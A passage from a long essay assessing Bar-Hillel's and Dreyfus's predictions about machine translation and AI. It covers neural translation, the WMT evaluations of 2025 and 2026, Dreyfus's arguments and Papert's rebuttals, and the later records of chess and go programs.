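The program prints *parc*, which is correct for "The box was in the pen", but it also prints *parc* for "The ink was in the pen". If it counts sequences of three words, the word "ink" is too far from "pen" to affect the choice. It got the first sentence right only because *parc* also means "park" and so is common in French writing. This is the kind of decision "on purely frequential reasons" that Bar-Hillel had warned against.

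Later statistical systems handled longer phrases and far more text, and by 2007 Google was using statistical translation throughout its free translation service. The systems were useful to millions of people, and they more or less confirmed Bar-Hillel's view that unedited machine output would not match a good translator's work.

### How a network settles the meaning of "pen"

In 2016 Google began replacing these systems with neural networks. In Google's own tests on isolated, fairly simple sentences, human raters found about 60% fewer errors in the new system's output than in the old system's.

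During training, such a network receives an English sentence and the beginning of a French translation that a person wrote. It assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gives the correct word a probability of 0.1, its error is

−ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3

whereas a probability of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1. An algorithm then changes all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats over many millions of sentences. Large language models, which now do much of the world's machine translation, learn in nearly the same way, but mostly from ordinary text without translations.

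The network represents each word as a long list of numbers. The word "pen" starts out with the same list wherever it occurs. In the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, each layer then modifies the list by mixing in information from the other words. The trained weights determine how much each word contributes. After several layers, "pen" in a story about a toddler has a different list from "pen" in a story about a clerk. Gongbo Tang, Rico Sennrich and Joakim Nivre found in 2019 that the sense of an ambiguous noun is much easier to identify from the later list than from the original one.

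Associating toys with children would not be enough, as Bar-Hillel's inkstand sentences show. The network also needs the order of the words, which it gets with its input, and information about how big things are. Nobody enters the sizes, but they affect what people write. People describe pens that leak in pockets or roll off desks, and pens that hold twenty sheep. They mention writing pens in boxes, but never boxes in writing pens. Weights that reflect these patterns predict the next word better, so training favours them.

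There is direct evidence that text contains such information. In 2022 Gabriel Grand and three colleagues took lists of numbers that a program had computed for each word, purely from which words occur near each other. They drew a line from words like "small" to words like "large" and noted where animal names fell along it. The order agreed well with people's ratings of the animals' sizes. A program can thus recover a good part of Bar-Hillel's universal encyclopedia from what people write about other things.

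### Tests of ambiguity

The pen sentence is no longer a good test, because it has appeared with its answer in so many textbooks and articles that a large language model could translate it correctly from memory. Tests with other ambiguous words are more informative. Annette Rios, Mathias Müller and Sennrich collected German sentences containing nouns with several possible English translations. Translation systems from 2016 chose the right sense 81% of the time, and those from 2018 did so 93% of the time. But in 2022 Niccolò Campolungo and colleagues tested systems on rarer meanings and found that many still tended to choose a word's more common sense, the same mistake Bar-Hillel's program would have made by printing "cortex" when a surgeon mentioned the bark of a tree.

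Pronouns are a harder test. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a set of puzzles called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. One reads: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A French translator has to work this out, because the pronoun is *il* for the trophy and *elle* for the suitcase. That requires the kind of knowledge Bar-Hillel had in mind, in this case knowledge of which object can contain which.

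In a 2016 contest, the best program solved 58% of a set of similar problems. By 2019 a neural network had reached about 90% on the original collection. In a later paper, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis, Morgenstern and other researchers wrote that they didn't think the programs had acquired human common sense, and they may well be right. But picking the correct pronoun is enough for translation. Bar-Hillel was wrong to claim that no "imaginable" program could settle this kind of ambiguity except by arbitrary rules.

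### The dispute over human parity

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had achieved "human parity" in translating news from Chinese into English. Bilingual raters had scored its sentences about as highly as those of professional translators, with no statistically significant difference.

Two groups soon objected. Samuel Läubli, Sennrich and Martin Volk gave the same translations to professional translators. These raters didn't find the human versions significantly more accurate when they saw isolated sentences, but they clearly preferred them when they saw whole documents. Raters who see only isolated sentences can't notice, for example, that a company's name has changed from one sentence to the next. They would also have missed Bar-Hillel's problem, since Little John and his toy box are introduced before the pen is. Antonio Toral and colleagues noticed that half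 of the Chinese test texts were translations from English, which made them easier to translate back. The human translators did better than the machine on texts originally written in Chinese.

Microsoft's result was real, but it covered only single sentences, some of them unusually easy. It was too early to claim that Bar-Hillel's goal had been reached.

### Machines against professionals in 2025

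The most thorough public comparison is the annual evaluation at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose organizers took both objections into account. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used texts first written in the source language and had them translated as whole documents. For news, speech and social media, they picked texts that a program had rated as hard to translate. They compared 60 systems, though people judged only the better ones. For most languages, professional translators marked every error they found as minor or major, then gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. They rated human translations the same way.

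At least one machine ranked above the human translation in nine of the 15 language pairs that had one. In the other six, the human translation ranked first or tied for first. The table gives some of the average scores.

| Translation | Best machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| English to Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 |
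| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |

One of the nine machine wins should be ignored. In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the best machine scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6, so something had evidently gone wrong with the translations or the ratings. Most of the other eight wins went to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model.

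Speech was the hardest material to translate, probably because most programs worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. For Estonian, the best system scored 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on literature. Literature scored high in most languages, but these scores are less impressive than they look because the texts came from very few stories, the organizers hadn't selected them for difficulty, and a scoring method based on marking errors gives little credit for style. In separate tests with specially written sentences, even the best systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms and grammatical gender in some languages.

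Kocmi and colleagues note that professionals produced the human translations, but that these didn't necessarily get as much checking as a sworn translation or a published novel. The raters also disagreed a good deal, and the correlation between their scores for Chinese was only 0.23. A difference of two or three points may therefore mean little, but the 13-point gap in Russian is hard to explain this way.

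### What has changed in 2026

For 2026, WMT (2026) announced 23 language pairs and a new method in which people compare translations directly. The organizers also encouraged their human translators to start from machine output, and decided to do without a human translation for many languages.

Kim, Park and Kim, in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), used a language model to rank the entries. Machine translations edited by humans had an average rank of 1.3, while human translations made from scratch averaged 13.3, behind many of the machines. An editor working with a machine seems to beat either of them alone. But Kim, Park and Kim suggest that the model may just rank translations higher when they stay close to the structure of the original, as edited machine output does.

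Such judges can be unreliable. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested how well automatic measures could rank up to eight translations of the same passage from the previous year's evaluation. The standard measures did little better than chance. Language models did much better, but their rankings still agreed only moderately with people's. Average scores over thousands of passages are more dependable, so they can at least show which languages are translated less well.

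By that kind of average, the gap between large and small languages is closing. Tencent's Hunyuan team, in *Hy-MT3* (2026), compared current systems on translation between English and two groups of languages, 33 main ones and 64 with less training text. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 95 out of 100 on the first group and 94 on the second, while Microsoft's ordinary translation service scored 89 and 79. Speakers of small languages therefore still get noticeably worse translations from some widely used products, even though much better products exist.

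The same team examined its previous model's translations of 5,000 samples from real use. An automatic check found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of the translations, and 21% left something out or added something. The team observed that such errors rarely show in a translation's fluency. That model was small and far from the best available, and its successor cut the share of samples with mistranslations by 43%. But many people use small models because they are cheap.

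### How much editing remains

Professional translation still involves a lot of post-editing, although less of the text now needs it. In the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* of the European Association for Machine Translation (2026), the makers of the translation platform AIDA Agents report that in an industrial test, 70% to 98% of segments (usually about a sentence each) were ready to publish without editing. That would leave 2% to 30% for a person to correct.

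The saving is smaller than it appears from these figures, because somebody has to find the faulty segments. If the machine can't reliably flag its own mistakes, an editor has to read all 1,000 segments to find the 20. A publisher who skips this step accepts that 20 segments may be wrong, which is fine for some manuals and dangerous for others. Bar-Hillel made this complaint in 1960 about smooth translations that were "95%" right.

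### A verdict on each claim

Bar-Hillel was right about timing, since no one achieved fully automatic high-quality translation for more than fifty years. His own optimistic forecast for translation centres was less accurate, and he had given it up by 1962.

He was also right that programs working from handwritten rules and facts would not match a qualified translator on ordinary texts. Météo succeeded only because weather bulletins are not ordinary texts. In 1960 he had named machines that learn as the alternative, and he was wrong to dismiss them two years later. Modern networks lack a child's inborn structure for language, but they make up for it by training on far more language than any child hears.

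Bar-Hillel was wrong about the limits of machine translation. He ruled out fully automatic, high-quality translation "not only in the near future but altogether", and in 1962 he said that machine quality would "never approach" a qualified translator's, even for scientific texts.

The best argument that machines still fall short starts from the word "qualified". In 2025, professionals produced better translations than any machine into Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese. Where a mistake could lead to a lawsuit or a death, machine output should be compared with a translation that a second expert has checked, which the WMT comparisons did not do. A good literary translator would also reject a count of errors as a measure of the work. Nobody has yet achieved FAHQT if it means that a client can have a machine translate any text in any language and safely use the result without an editor.

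But that is a stricter standard than Bar-Hillel's, which was to match the average qualified translator. By his standard, machines had achieved fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) of general texts by 2025 in several language pairs, including English to Russian and Czech to German.

Bar-Hillel underestimated what could be learned from statistics on how people use words, which was probably his most serious error. He was right that simple word frequencies are a poor guide to meaning, as the IBM method shows. He was also right that fluent mistakes are dangerous, and the danger has grown as mistakes have become rarer and readers have less reason to look for them. Researchers still use his favourite kind of evidence, the invented counterexample. Since 2018, WMT has invited them to submit sets of sentences designed to expose what the systems get wrong.

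Bar-Hillel recommended pairing machines with human editors because he thought the machines would always need them. This became a normal way to translate, though it took decades longer than he first hoped. A growing share of machine translations no longer needs an editor, and editors increasingly look for the few sentences that still need correction.

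## What did Dreyfus argue in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence"?

Unlike Bar-Hillel, Hubert Dreyfus had never worked in the field he criticized. He taught philosophy at MIT in the early 1960s. According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), Dreyfus's students told him that computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete, and that Minsky and his colleagues would soon have a machine that could know and perceive by itself. Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, and RAND then hired Hubert as a consultant to evaluate Newell and Simon's research.

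Dreyfus gave an informal talk at RAND in August 1964 and expanded it into a paper of about 90 pages. Newell and Simon criticized it vigorously, according to Brey, and RAND released it over their objections. It appeared in December 1965 with a notice that the views were the author's and not RAND's. Simon nevertheless said later that he resented "the RAND name attached to that garbage".

Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, described his work since 1965 as "a repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition" that symbolic AI would fail. The intuition came from studying Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy and the work of Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who belong to phenomenology, a tradition that starts from how people experience the world. Dreyfus was confident of his conclusion before he had a satisfactory argument for it. McCorduck, in *Machines Who Think*,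 a history of AI, presents him as committed to his view and finding only what he expected to find, but she says the same of the scientists on the other side. His early confidence doesn't count against his arguments, but it may explain why "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" contains so many of them.

### Early success, then stagnation

Dreyfus asked how far a digital computer could match the simple intelligence of children and some animals, as in playing games, solving easy problems, reading sentences and recognizing patterns. He left aside whether a robot could fall in love. In the first three areas, he found that an early success was followed by high hopes and then by unexpected difficulties. Pattern recognition had been hard from the start.

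The early success in games was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which beat a former Connecticut champion. Chess programs did less well. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon announced a chess program that still had bugs. In its last official game, in October 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. The only improvement Dreyfus could see in the nine years since the Los Alamos program had beaten a beginner was that machines now played badly on a full board instead of a six-by-six one.

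In problem solving, the early successes were the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver. But in December 1962 Newell listed the difficulties of organizing such programs and admitted that most were still unsolved to some extent. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, had written in 1960 that almost no expert would dispute that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they did not. On translation, Dreyfus relied on Bar-Hillel and on Anthony Oettinger, who had built one of the first mechanical dictionaries and by 1963 called the outlook for full automation "grim".

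Pattern-recognition programs could read hand-sent Morse code and hand-printed letters, but programmers usually had to tell them which features to look for. Dreyfus acknowledged that a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler generated its own features, but he thought it had not yet proved much because it recognized only five letters. He also collected forecasts of a machine that could read print. In 1957 one researcher expected it in about two years, in 1959 Bar-Hillel reported an estimate of five years, and in 1963 Oettinger saw no versatile print reader in the foreseeable future. When two AI researchers defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal, Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon.

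Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, attacked nearly all of this. Seymour Papert was a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, and his long, angry draft was subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". He complained that most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology of the field's earliest papers, and that anyone who read only early work would find early success and no later progress. He said the chess program had played only five or six games and was almost certainly full of bugs, and that a newer one at MIT had since beaten Dreyfus. He added that several dozen kinds of print reader were on sale by 1968, and that the remaining problem was to make them cheaper than typists.

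Papert was right about chess. A few games by an unfinished program are weak evidence of what chess programs can do, and even weaker evidence of what computers can do. His defence of the field is less convincing. He argued that a maturing science turns to technical problems, so an outsider mistakes its maturity for stagnation, just as an expert on aircraft metals may be unable to build an aeroplane. This can happen, but researchers in a stagnant field could make the same argument. Dreyfus had measured AI against its own leaders' forecasts, and by that standard it was doing badly in 1965. Gelernter's deadline had passed, and Simon's forecast of a chess champion had two years to run.

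Papert also defended Simon's honesty. Dreyfus had accused Simon of answering the failures in computer chess with a 1962 article that announced a program for "highly creative" endgames and gave the impression that the championship was close. Papert pointed out that the article was about a set of rules for finding checkmates in the middle game, which people had followed by hand. Four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon called machine chess mediocre, and Dreyfus quotes that admission elsewhere in his paper. Dreyfus had also quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's praise of chess programs but left out the next sentence, in which Wiener says that they sometimes "commit absurdities". These corrections weaken the charge of deception, but Simon's forecast was no closer to coming true.

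### Three human abilities

Dreyfus thought the difficulties had a common source. People succeed in these areas, he argued, because they have abilities that programs lack.

For games, Dreyfus used the example of a chess player whom Newell and Simon had asked to think aloud. The player began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook", and only then worked through possible moves and replies. Dreyfus called the working-through "counting out" and the noticing "zeroing in". Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves estimated that a person considers fewer than a hundred positions before choosing a move, so Dreyfus thought it impossible that the player had found the rook by checking every piece and its defenders. He proposed that people are dimly aware of the whole board, as they may be of a clock's ticking that they notice only when it stops, and that this "fringe consciousness"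 makes one part of the board look promising or dangerous. He also asked why, if the player had been counting out unconsciously, that process would stop at the rook and leave the rest to slow, conscious effort.

One possible answer is that a quick, crude process picks out what deserves attention and a slow, careful one then examines it. Chess programs already had these two stages, and Papert compares zeroing in to their "plausible move generator", which selects a few moves before the search begins. A computer can also find an undefended rook easily, by quickly checking every piece on the board. Writing a generator that detects everything a master would notice is much harder, and here Dreyfus had identified a real weakness of the programs.

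On problem solving, Dreyfus cited Newell and Simon's comparison of the General Problem Solver with a person doing the same logic exercise. At one point the person went back and corrected an earlier step, and nothing in the program corresponded to this. Dreyfus concluded that people can tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones. He found further support in a later version of the program, which planned a proof using operations classed as essential and then filled in the details. Newell, Shaw and Simon had divided the twelve permitted operations into eight essential ones, such as replacing "P or P" with "P", and four inessential ones, such as replacing "P or Q" with "Q or P". They had done this themselves before they wrote the program, so it never had to work out which operations were essential.

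This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because it concerns what a particular program did and what its makers did for it. It doesn't show that no program could make the division. Newell, Shaw and Simon called an operation essential if it made a large change in how an expression looked, and a program could measure that by trying each operation on a few hundred expressions. Outside logic, however, the biggest change is often not the most important, and nobody had a general test for importance.

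The third ability is tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" if a parent says it to a child in a crowd, but "stand one mile away" if one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos, where the atomic bomb was developed. The phrase is vague even in context, but precise enough for the purpose. Dreyfus thought that a computer would need strict rules to interpret it, and that none exist because people don't use language that way. He quoted Bar-Hillel's pen argument at length to show how many facts might affect a sentence's meaning.

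Recognizing patterns takes all three abilities. People can identify an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by its resemblance to a typical one, even if they can't name a feature that all Cézannes share. Dreyfus contrasted this with some brain-injured patients, who recognize a triangle only by counting its sides and recalling that triangles have three. These patients can't cope with everyday life, and he thought computers had much the same limitation.

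Papert accepted that an intelligent robot would need to tell the essential from the accidental. He asked how Dreyfus knew that programs failed at this because they were computers rather than because they lacked knowledge. People learn to see what matters in chess over years of play, while the programs of 1965 contained little beyond the rules and a few general principles. A fair comparison would match a program with a person of equal knowledge, such as a beginner. The objection is strong because Dreyfus had no evidence that could separate the two explanations.

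### Must thinking consist of discrete steps?

Dreyfus argued that AI researchers remained optimistic despite these serious difficulties because they held what he called the associationist assumption, that all thinking consists of simple, separate steps like those of a digital computer. On this view, people must already be solving these problems step by step, so programmers only have to find the steps.

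Dreyfus first attacked the evidence from psychology. Newell and Simon had reported that their program completely explained one person's behaviour on a task, with five exceptions. Dreyfus asked how people would have reacted if Galileo had announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. The comparison is harsh, since no theory of human behaviour is as exact as the law of falling bodies. But he had a good point that their reasoning was circular. Newell and Simon filled gaps in the match between the program and the person by assuming that the person had carried out the missing steps unconsciously, then counted the match as evidence that people think in such steps.

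Others defended the assumption on general grounds. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, argued that computers can be programmed to think because thinking is information processing and computers can process any information. Dreyfus replied that this holds only if people's information processing can be spelled out in full. He cited evidence that nerve cells, which many had supposed simply switch on and off, also combine signals of varying strength before they fire. He also compared the brain to a chemical solution settling into equilibrium. A computer could calculate the result in many small steps, but the solution itself calculates nothing. Similarly, a step-by-step description of thinking wouldn't prove that people think step by step.

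The argument so far is sound, but it is about people. Dreyfus admitted that it did not rule out a machine getting the same results in a different way.

Some of his examples went further and described what machines could not do. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Dreyfus wrote that a machine scanning the lines point by point would "simply perceive the lines as equal". Papert replied that some existing programs were subject to an illusion in the same direction, because a program that looks for a line must also look at the space around it. Dreyfus also claimed that a machine could not see the outline drawing of a transparent cube first as facing one way and then the other. Papert answered that a program by Adolfo Guzman, which sorted the regions of a drawing into solid objects, could easily be made to do this. He called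 this kind of mistake, declaring a procedure impossible because one can't think how to carry it out, the "unthinkable fallacy".

### Three arguments for a limit

In the last part of the paper, Dreyfus turned from how machines process information to what information they can receive. He argued that a digital computer needs data in separate, unambiguous pieces, which everyday life doesn't supply. He concluded that for many tasks "the computer cannot be given the information it is to process", and gave three arguments for this.

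One of Dreyfus's arguments concerns the number of facts that may be relevant. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may just have quarrelled with the owner, and in some races this decides the result. A machine that examined every such possibility would never finish. If it left some out, Dreyfus wrote, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

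Papert pointed out that any intelligent person would do the same. A bettor who had never heard of the allergy would lose the money too. Papert used the term "superhuman human fallacy" for the mistake of comparing machines with people who never overlook anything. His objection is right, and it refutes the claim that machines must be inferior because they ignore some facts.

Papert also complained that Dreyfus imagined a computer reading through its whole memory to find anything. In an alphabetical telephone directory with a million names, one can open the book in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat. Since

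2^20 = 1,048,576

about 20 steps are enough, whereas reading from the beginning would take 500,000 on average. But this works only for someone who already knows which name to look up. To find out who has a given number, as Papert himself noted, one has to read half the book on average. At the racetrack, the machine's main difficulty is to realize that allergies are worth looking up. Fast searching doesn't solve that problem, so a good part of the argument survives as a description of a hard task. It just doesn't prove that the task is impossible.

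Dreyfus also argued that, to plan a solution to a vaguely stated problem, a program has to decide which facts and operations matter. A second program could make that decision, but it would need its own way of telling what matters, which would require a third program, and so on. Dreyfus thought this regress could end only if the programmer specified by hand what mattered. People avoid it, he thought, because they start with a vague dissatisfaction and find out what they needed when something relieves it.

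A machine could escape in a similar way if a programmer supplied only a crude measure of success and the program tried out different ideas of what matters, keeping those that raised its score. Samuel's checkers program already adjusted the importance of its strategies somewhat like this. The programmer still has to provide the measure, which is easy in checkers but difficult in most of life. But people also start with things they didn't choose, such as hunger and pain, so a starting point from outside can't by itself rule out intelligence.

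The last argument is about context. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and their meanings depend on it in turn. A computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any word, Dreyfus argued, and would go round in a circle. Papert replied with a pair of equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Here too x depends on y and y on x, but adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1, without either having to be known first. Dreyfus had similarly claimed that in chess, a precise definition of "danger" would eventually have to mention danger again. Papert answered that programmers use such definitions all the time. For instance, the factorial of a number is that number times the factorial of the number below it, and the factorial of 0 is 1. The definition refers to itself but stops at 0, so the factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6.

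This settles the logical question, but a practical difficulty remains. A program can compare the possible combinations of meanings and choose the one that makes the most sense as a whole, but the number of combinations multiplies with every ambiguous word, as it did in Bar-Hillel's Russian sentences. This combinatorial explosion is a reason to expect slow progress, but it is not a contradiction, as the circle would be. The solution also leaves open how a program would judge which combination makes the most sense. Papert conceded that calculations with many interdependent variables raise deep mathematical problems, and that ambiguity was a serious obstacle in speech, vision and language.

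### Four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four areas by how much they require the human abilities he had described. The table below gives his examples and verdict for each area.

| Area | Examples | Programs available | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic: meaning and context are irrelevant, and people learn by repetition | Memory games, mazes solved by trial and error, word-by-word translation, responses to rigid patterns | Decision trees, searches through lists | Computers can do it |
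| II. Non-formal: meaning and context matter but are not explicit, and people learn from clear examples | Riddles, loosely defined problems, translation of natural language, recognition of varied and distorted patterns | None | Digital computers cannot do it |
| III. Simple formal: all meanings are explicit, and people learn by rule | Noughts and crosses, nim, checkers, proofs in simple logic, reading a typed page | Exact procedures, or searches of limited size | Computers can do it, and progress should continue |
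| IV. Complex formal: explicit in principle but too large to calculate, and people learn by rule and practice | Chess, go, complicated combinatorial problems, proofs in harder mathematics, complex patterns in noise | Heuristics that cut down the search | Computers can do it only to a small extent |

Dreyfus thought researchers had succeeded in areas I and III and wrongly expected the same success in II and IV because they believed all intelligent behaviour lies on a single scale.

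The boundary between areas III and IV is the weakest part of the scheme. Dreyfus put checkers on one side and chess on the other because in checkers, he wrote, one can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert took seven as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in checkers. Looking twenty moves ahead then means examining

7^20 ≈ 80,000,000,000,000,000

lines of play. At a million lines a second, that takes about 2,500 years for one move. If Dreyfus meant only that a program can sometimes follow a long forced sequence of captures, the same is true of chess. Samuel's program played well without examining everything, so its success gave no reason to think that chess was a different kind of problem.

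Dreyfus wrote that the difference between simple and complex systems "need not be absolute", although he thought that in practice it became a difference in kind. He called the number of possibilities in chess "only a practical objection", but a few pages later he said that the limits of a heuristic chess program would become a matter of principle. He based the stronger statement on a supposed circularity in the definition of danger, which Papert's reply removes. Without that circularity, his claim is only about the speed of computers and the quality of heuristics, both of which can improve.

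Area II is more plausible as a separate category. Nobody in 1965 could write down the rules by which people understand a riddle or recognize a friend in a crowd. But Dreyfus needed to show that no digital computer could do these things, which doesn't follow from nobody being able to write down the rules.

### The step from "stalled" to "limited"

Dreyfus suggested in two places that AI was close to its limit. At the end of the second part, he wrote that only experiment could determine how far faster machines, better programming languages and clever heuristics would push back the frontier. In the next sentence he added that the slowdown and the failed predictions "suggest the boundary may be near". In the conclusion he wrote that current difficulties suggest "the boundary is near", and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". Nothing in between shows where the boundary lies. He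 meant his three arguments for a limit to prove only that one exists, "near or far off".

A slowdown in all four areas implies a nearby boundary only if they slowed down for the same reason, and that reason was the digital computer itself. Papert listed other explanations. Some tasks are beyond any finite machine, but in other cases researchers lack a theory, money and computing power, or enough talented people. He thought the early experiments had been tiny, with less programming effort than an ordinary piece of system software. Even if they had reached the limits of their machines, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. Papert's most damaging objection is probably that Dreyfus hardly considered the size of computers. It removes the reason for thinking that the failures of small machines had revealed a permanent limit, though it doesn't show that larger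 ones would succeed.

The other place is the beginning of the third part, where Dreyfus argued that some information is inaccessible to a digital machine. He assumed that a machine that uses definite symbols can represent only definite meanings. Papert answered that the letter x in a program is a perfectly definite symbol, even though the number it stands for is completely indefinite until something fixes its value. He also described a robot that sorts building blocks. Its program is completely explicit, but the instructions only move data about, and none of them is a rule like "if six edges are visible, it is a block". Someone who studied the robot without seeing the program might never find an exact rule for what it counts as a block. A digital machine can therefore follow exact rules at one level and behave in a way that nobody can reduce to exact rules at another. Dreyfus had no answer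 to this in 1965, and his argument for a limit fails without one.

Dreyfus wrote that the only way to make a computer understand and translate language was "to program it to learn about the world", and quoted Bar-Hillel's remark about machines that learn. But he thought that learning a language already requires the three human abilities, so a machine could not acquire them that way. The only language-learning program he found interesting, one of Feigenbaum's, memorized pairs of nonsense syllables, which he fairly said has little to do with language. Like Bar-Hillel two or three years earlier, he argued against learning machines mainly by pointing out how little the existing ones could do.

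Dreyfus made his boldest claim in the summary at the front of the paper. He wrote that significant progress in areas II and IV "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human brain. This reads like a claim about limits, since it excludes digital computers whatever their programs. Yet in the second part he had accepted that the brain's processes obey the laws of physics and chemistry, that equations can describe them, and that a digital computer with enough memory and time could solve the equations. A digital computer could then, in principle, do anything the brain does. He set this possibility aside because nobody knew the equations and solving even the simplest would take far too long. Both reasons concern the science and machines of 1965, so they can't support a claim about what any digital computer could ever do.

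After that concession, Dreyfus could defend at most a claim about method. The claim is that programs that handle everyday situations by searching through explicit facts and rules will not match people, because people don't seem to have them for most of what they do. The GPS comparison, the chess player's rook and "stand near me" all support this claim, and Papert's objections weaken it much less than they weaken the claim about computers in general. Dreyfus wrote in 1992 that nobody had been able to prove symbolic AI impossible.

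The comparison to alchemy in Dreyfus's title also fits a claim about method. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this early success encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Dreyfus pointed out that people did eventually get gold from lead, but only after they had given up alchemy and learned about the atomic nucleus. The alchemists were right that it could be done but wrong about the method and how soon it would work.

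Much like Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus recommended that people and digital computers work together in the near future. A person would structure the problem and the machine would do the detailed calculation. He thought a chess player who could pick out the interesting part of the board and let a computer count out the possible moves would be "a formidable opponent". In the long run, he wanted research on machines that were not digital. He took the idea from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had asked whether engineers could design a computer that worked naturally with patterns, concepts and vague similarities.

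## How did Dreyfus's predictions turn out?

Dreyfus set hardly any deadlines in 1965, but he said what digital computers could and couldn't do in each of his four areas. They succeeded in areas I and III, as he expected. His record therefore depends on area IV (chess, go and hard mathematics), where he expected little from computers, and area II (language, recognition and everyday life), where he expected nothing.

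### Chess

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." The claim was out of date within two years. Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, wrote Mac Hack, which in early 1967 became the first program to beat a person in a tournament game. Papert then arranged for Dreyfus to play it, and Dreyfus lost. A bulletin of the Association for Computing Machinery reported the loss under a headline that ended "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus". Simon later described the game as a cliffhanger between two weak players. Dreyfus was losing badly when he found a way to threaten the program's queen, but the program kept giving check until it forced an exchange of queens, and then checkmated him.

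Papert had understood Dreyfus to be explaining that computers couldn't play chess, but Dreyfus complained that he had never said this. Both had some grounds. Dreyfus had called the size of the game only a practical objection, but on the previous page he had written that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot".

Mac Hack showed that competent amateur chess had been much closer than Dreyfus's paper suggested. It also did a crude version of what he called zeroing in. For each position it picked out the most plausible moves, usually 15 for each of the first two moves ahead, nine for each of the next two and seven for the fifth. That makes

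15 × 15 × 9 × 9 × 7 = 127,575

lines of play, where a full search would have 35^5, or about 52.5 million. The game had no bearing on how people choose their moves, and it didn't rescue Simon's forecast. Dreyfus had hoped that AI researchers would meet in November 1967, ten years after Simon's speech, "to measure their vision against reality". When the month came, the best program was an average club player at most.

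Chess programs later improved by giving up most of this selection. In the 1970s the leading programs began to examine every legal move, at least for the first several moves. Dreyfus had noticed in 1965 that programs without heuristics did as well as those with them, or better, wherever the two had been compared. But he thought the chess tree was too big to search without heuristics, and he objected that pruning it would discard combinations a person might find.

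One kind of pruning discards nothing of value. Suppose a program finds that a certain move loses the queen to a certain reply. It can drop the move without looking at the other replies, because the opponent already has a good enough one. This technique, alpha-beta pruning, always gives the same result as a full search to the same depth. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, looking twelve moves ahead means scoring

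2 × 35^6 − 1 ≈ 3.7 billion

positions, compared with 35^12, or 3.4 billion billion, for a full search. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed the pruned search takes 18 seconds and the full one 535 years.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. Dreyfus responded that chess was an isolated domain, cut off from the rest of human life. That is true, but it was just as true in 1965, when he wrote that computers could handle such games only to a small extent. People had written nearly all of Deep Blue's chess knowledge, so it belonged to symbolic AI, and its win also counts against Dreyfus's view that symbolic AI was near its limit.

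His advice about human-machine teams held up for a time. In 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a chess match in which both used computers. In 2005 two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Such teams had an advantage as long as the programs had weaknesses that a person could recognize. By the late 2010s the best programs had so few that a person who overruled them was probably more likely to make a move worse than better.

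### Go

Go supports Dreyfus better than chess does. A go position offers about 250 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead means examining 62,500 lines, compared with 1,225 in chess. Scoring the positions is harder still. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead in chess, but nobody wrote a comparable rule for go. Go programs that relied on handwritten rules never came close to professional strength.

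AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. It used one neural network, trained on the games of strong players, to assign a probability to each possible move, and another to estimate which side would win from a given position. A search then explored the moves that the first network rated highly. This is close to how Dreyfus thought people play, with the networks zeroing in and the search counting out. He was right that counting out wasn't enough, but a digital computer could also zero in, which he had thought impossible.

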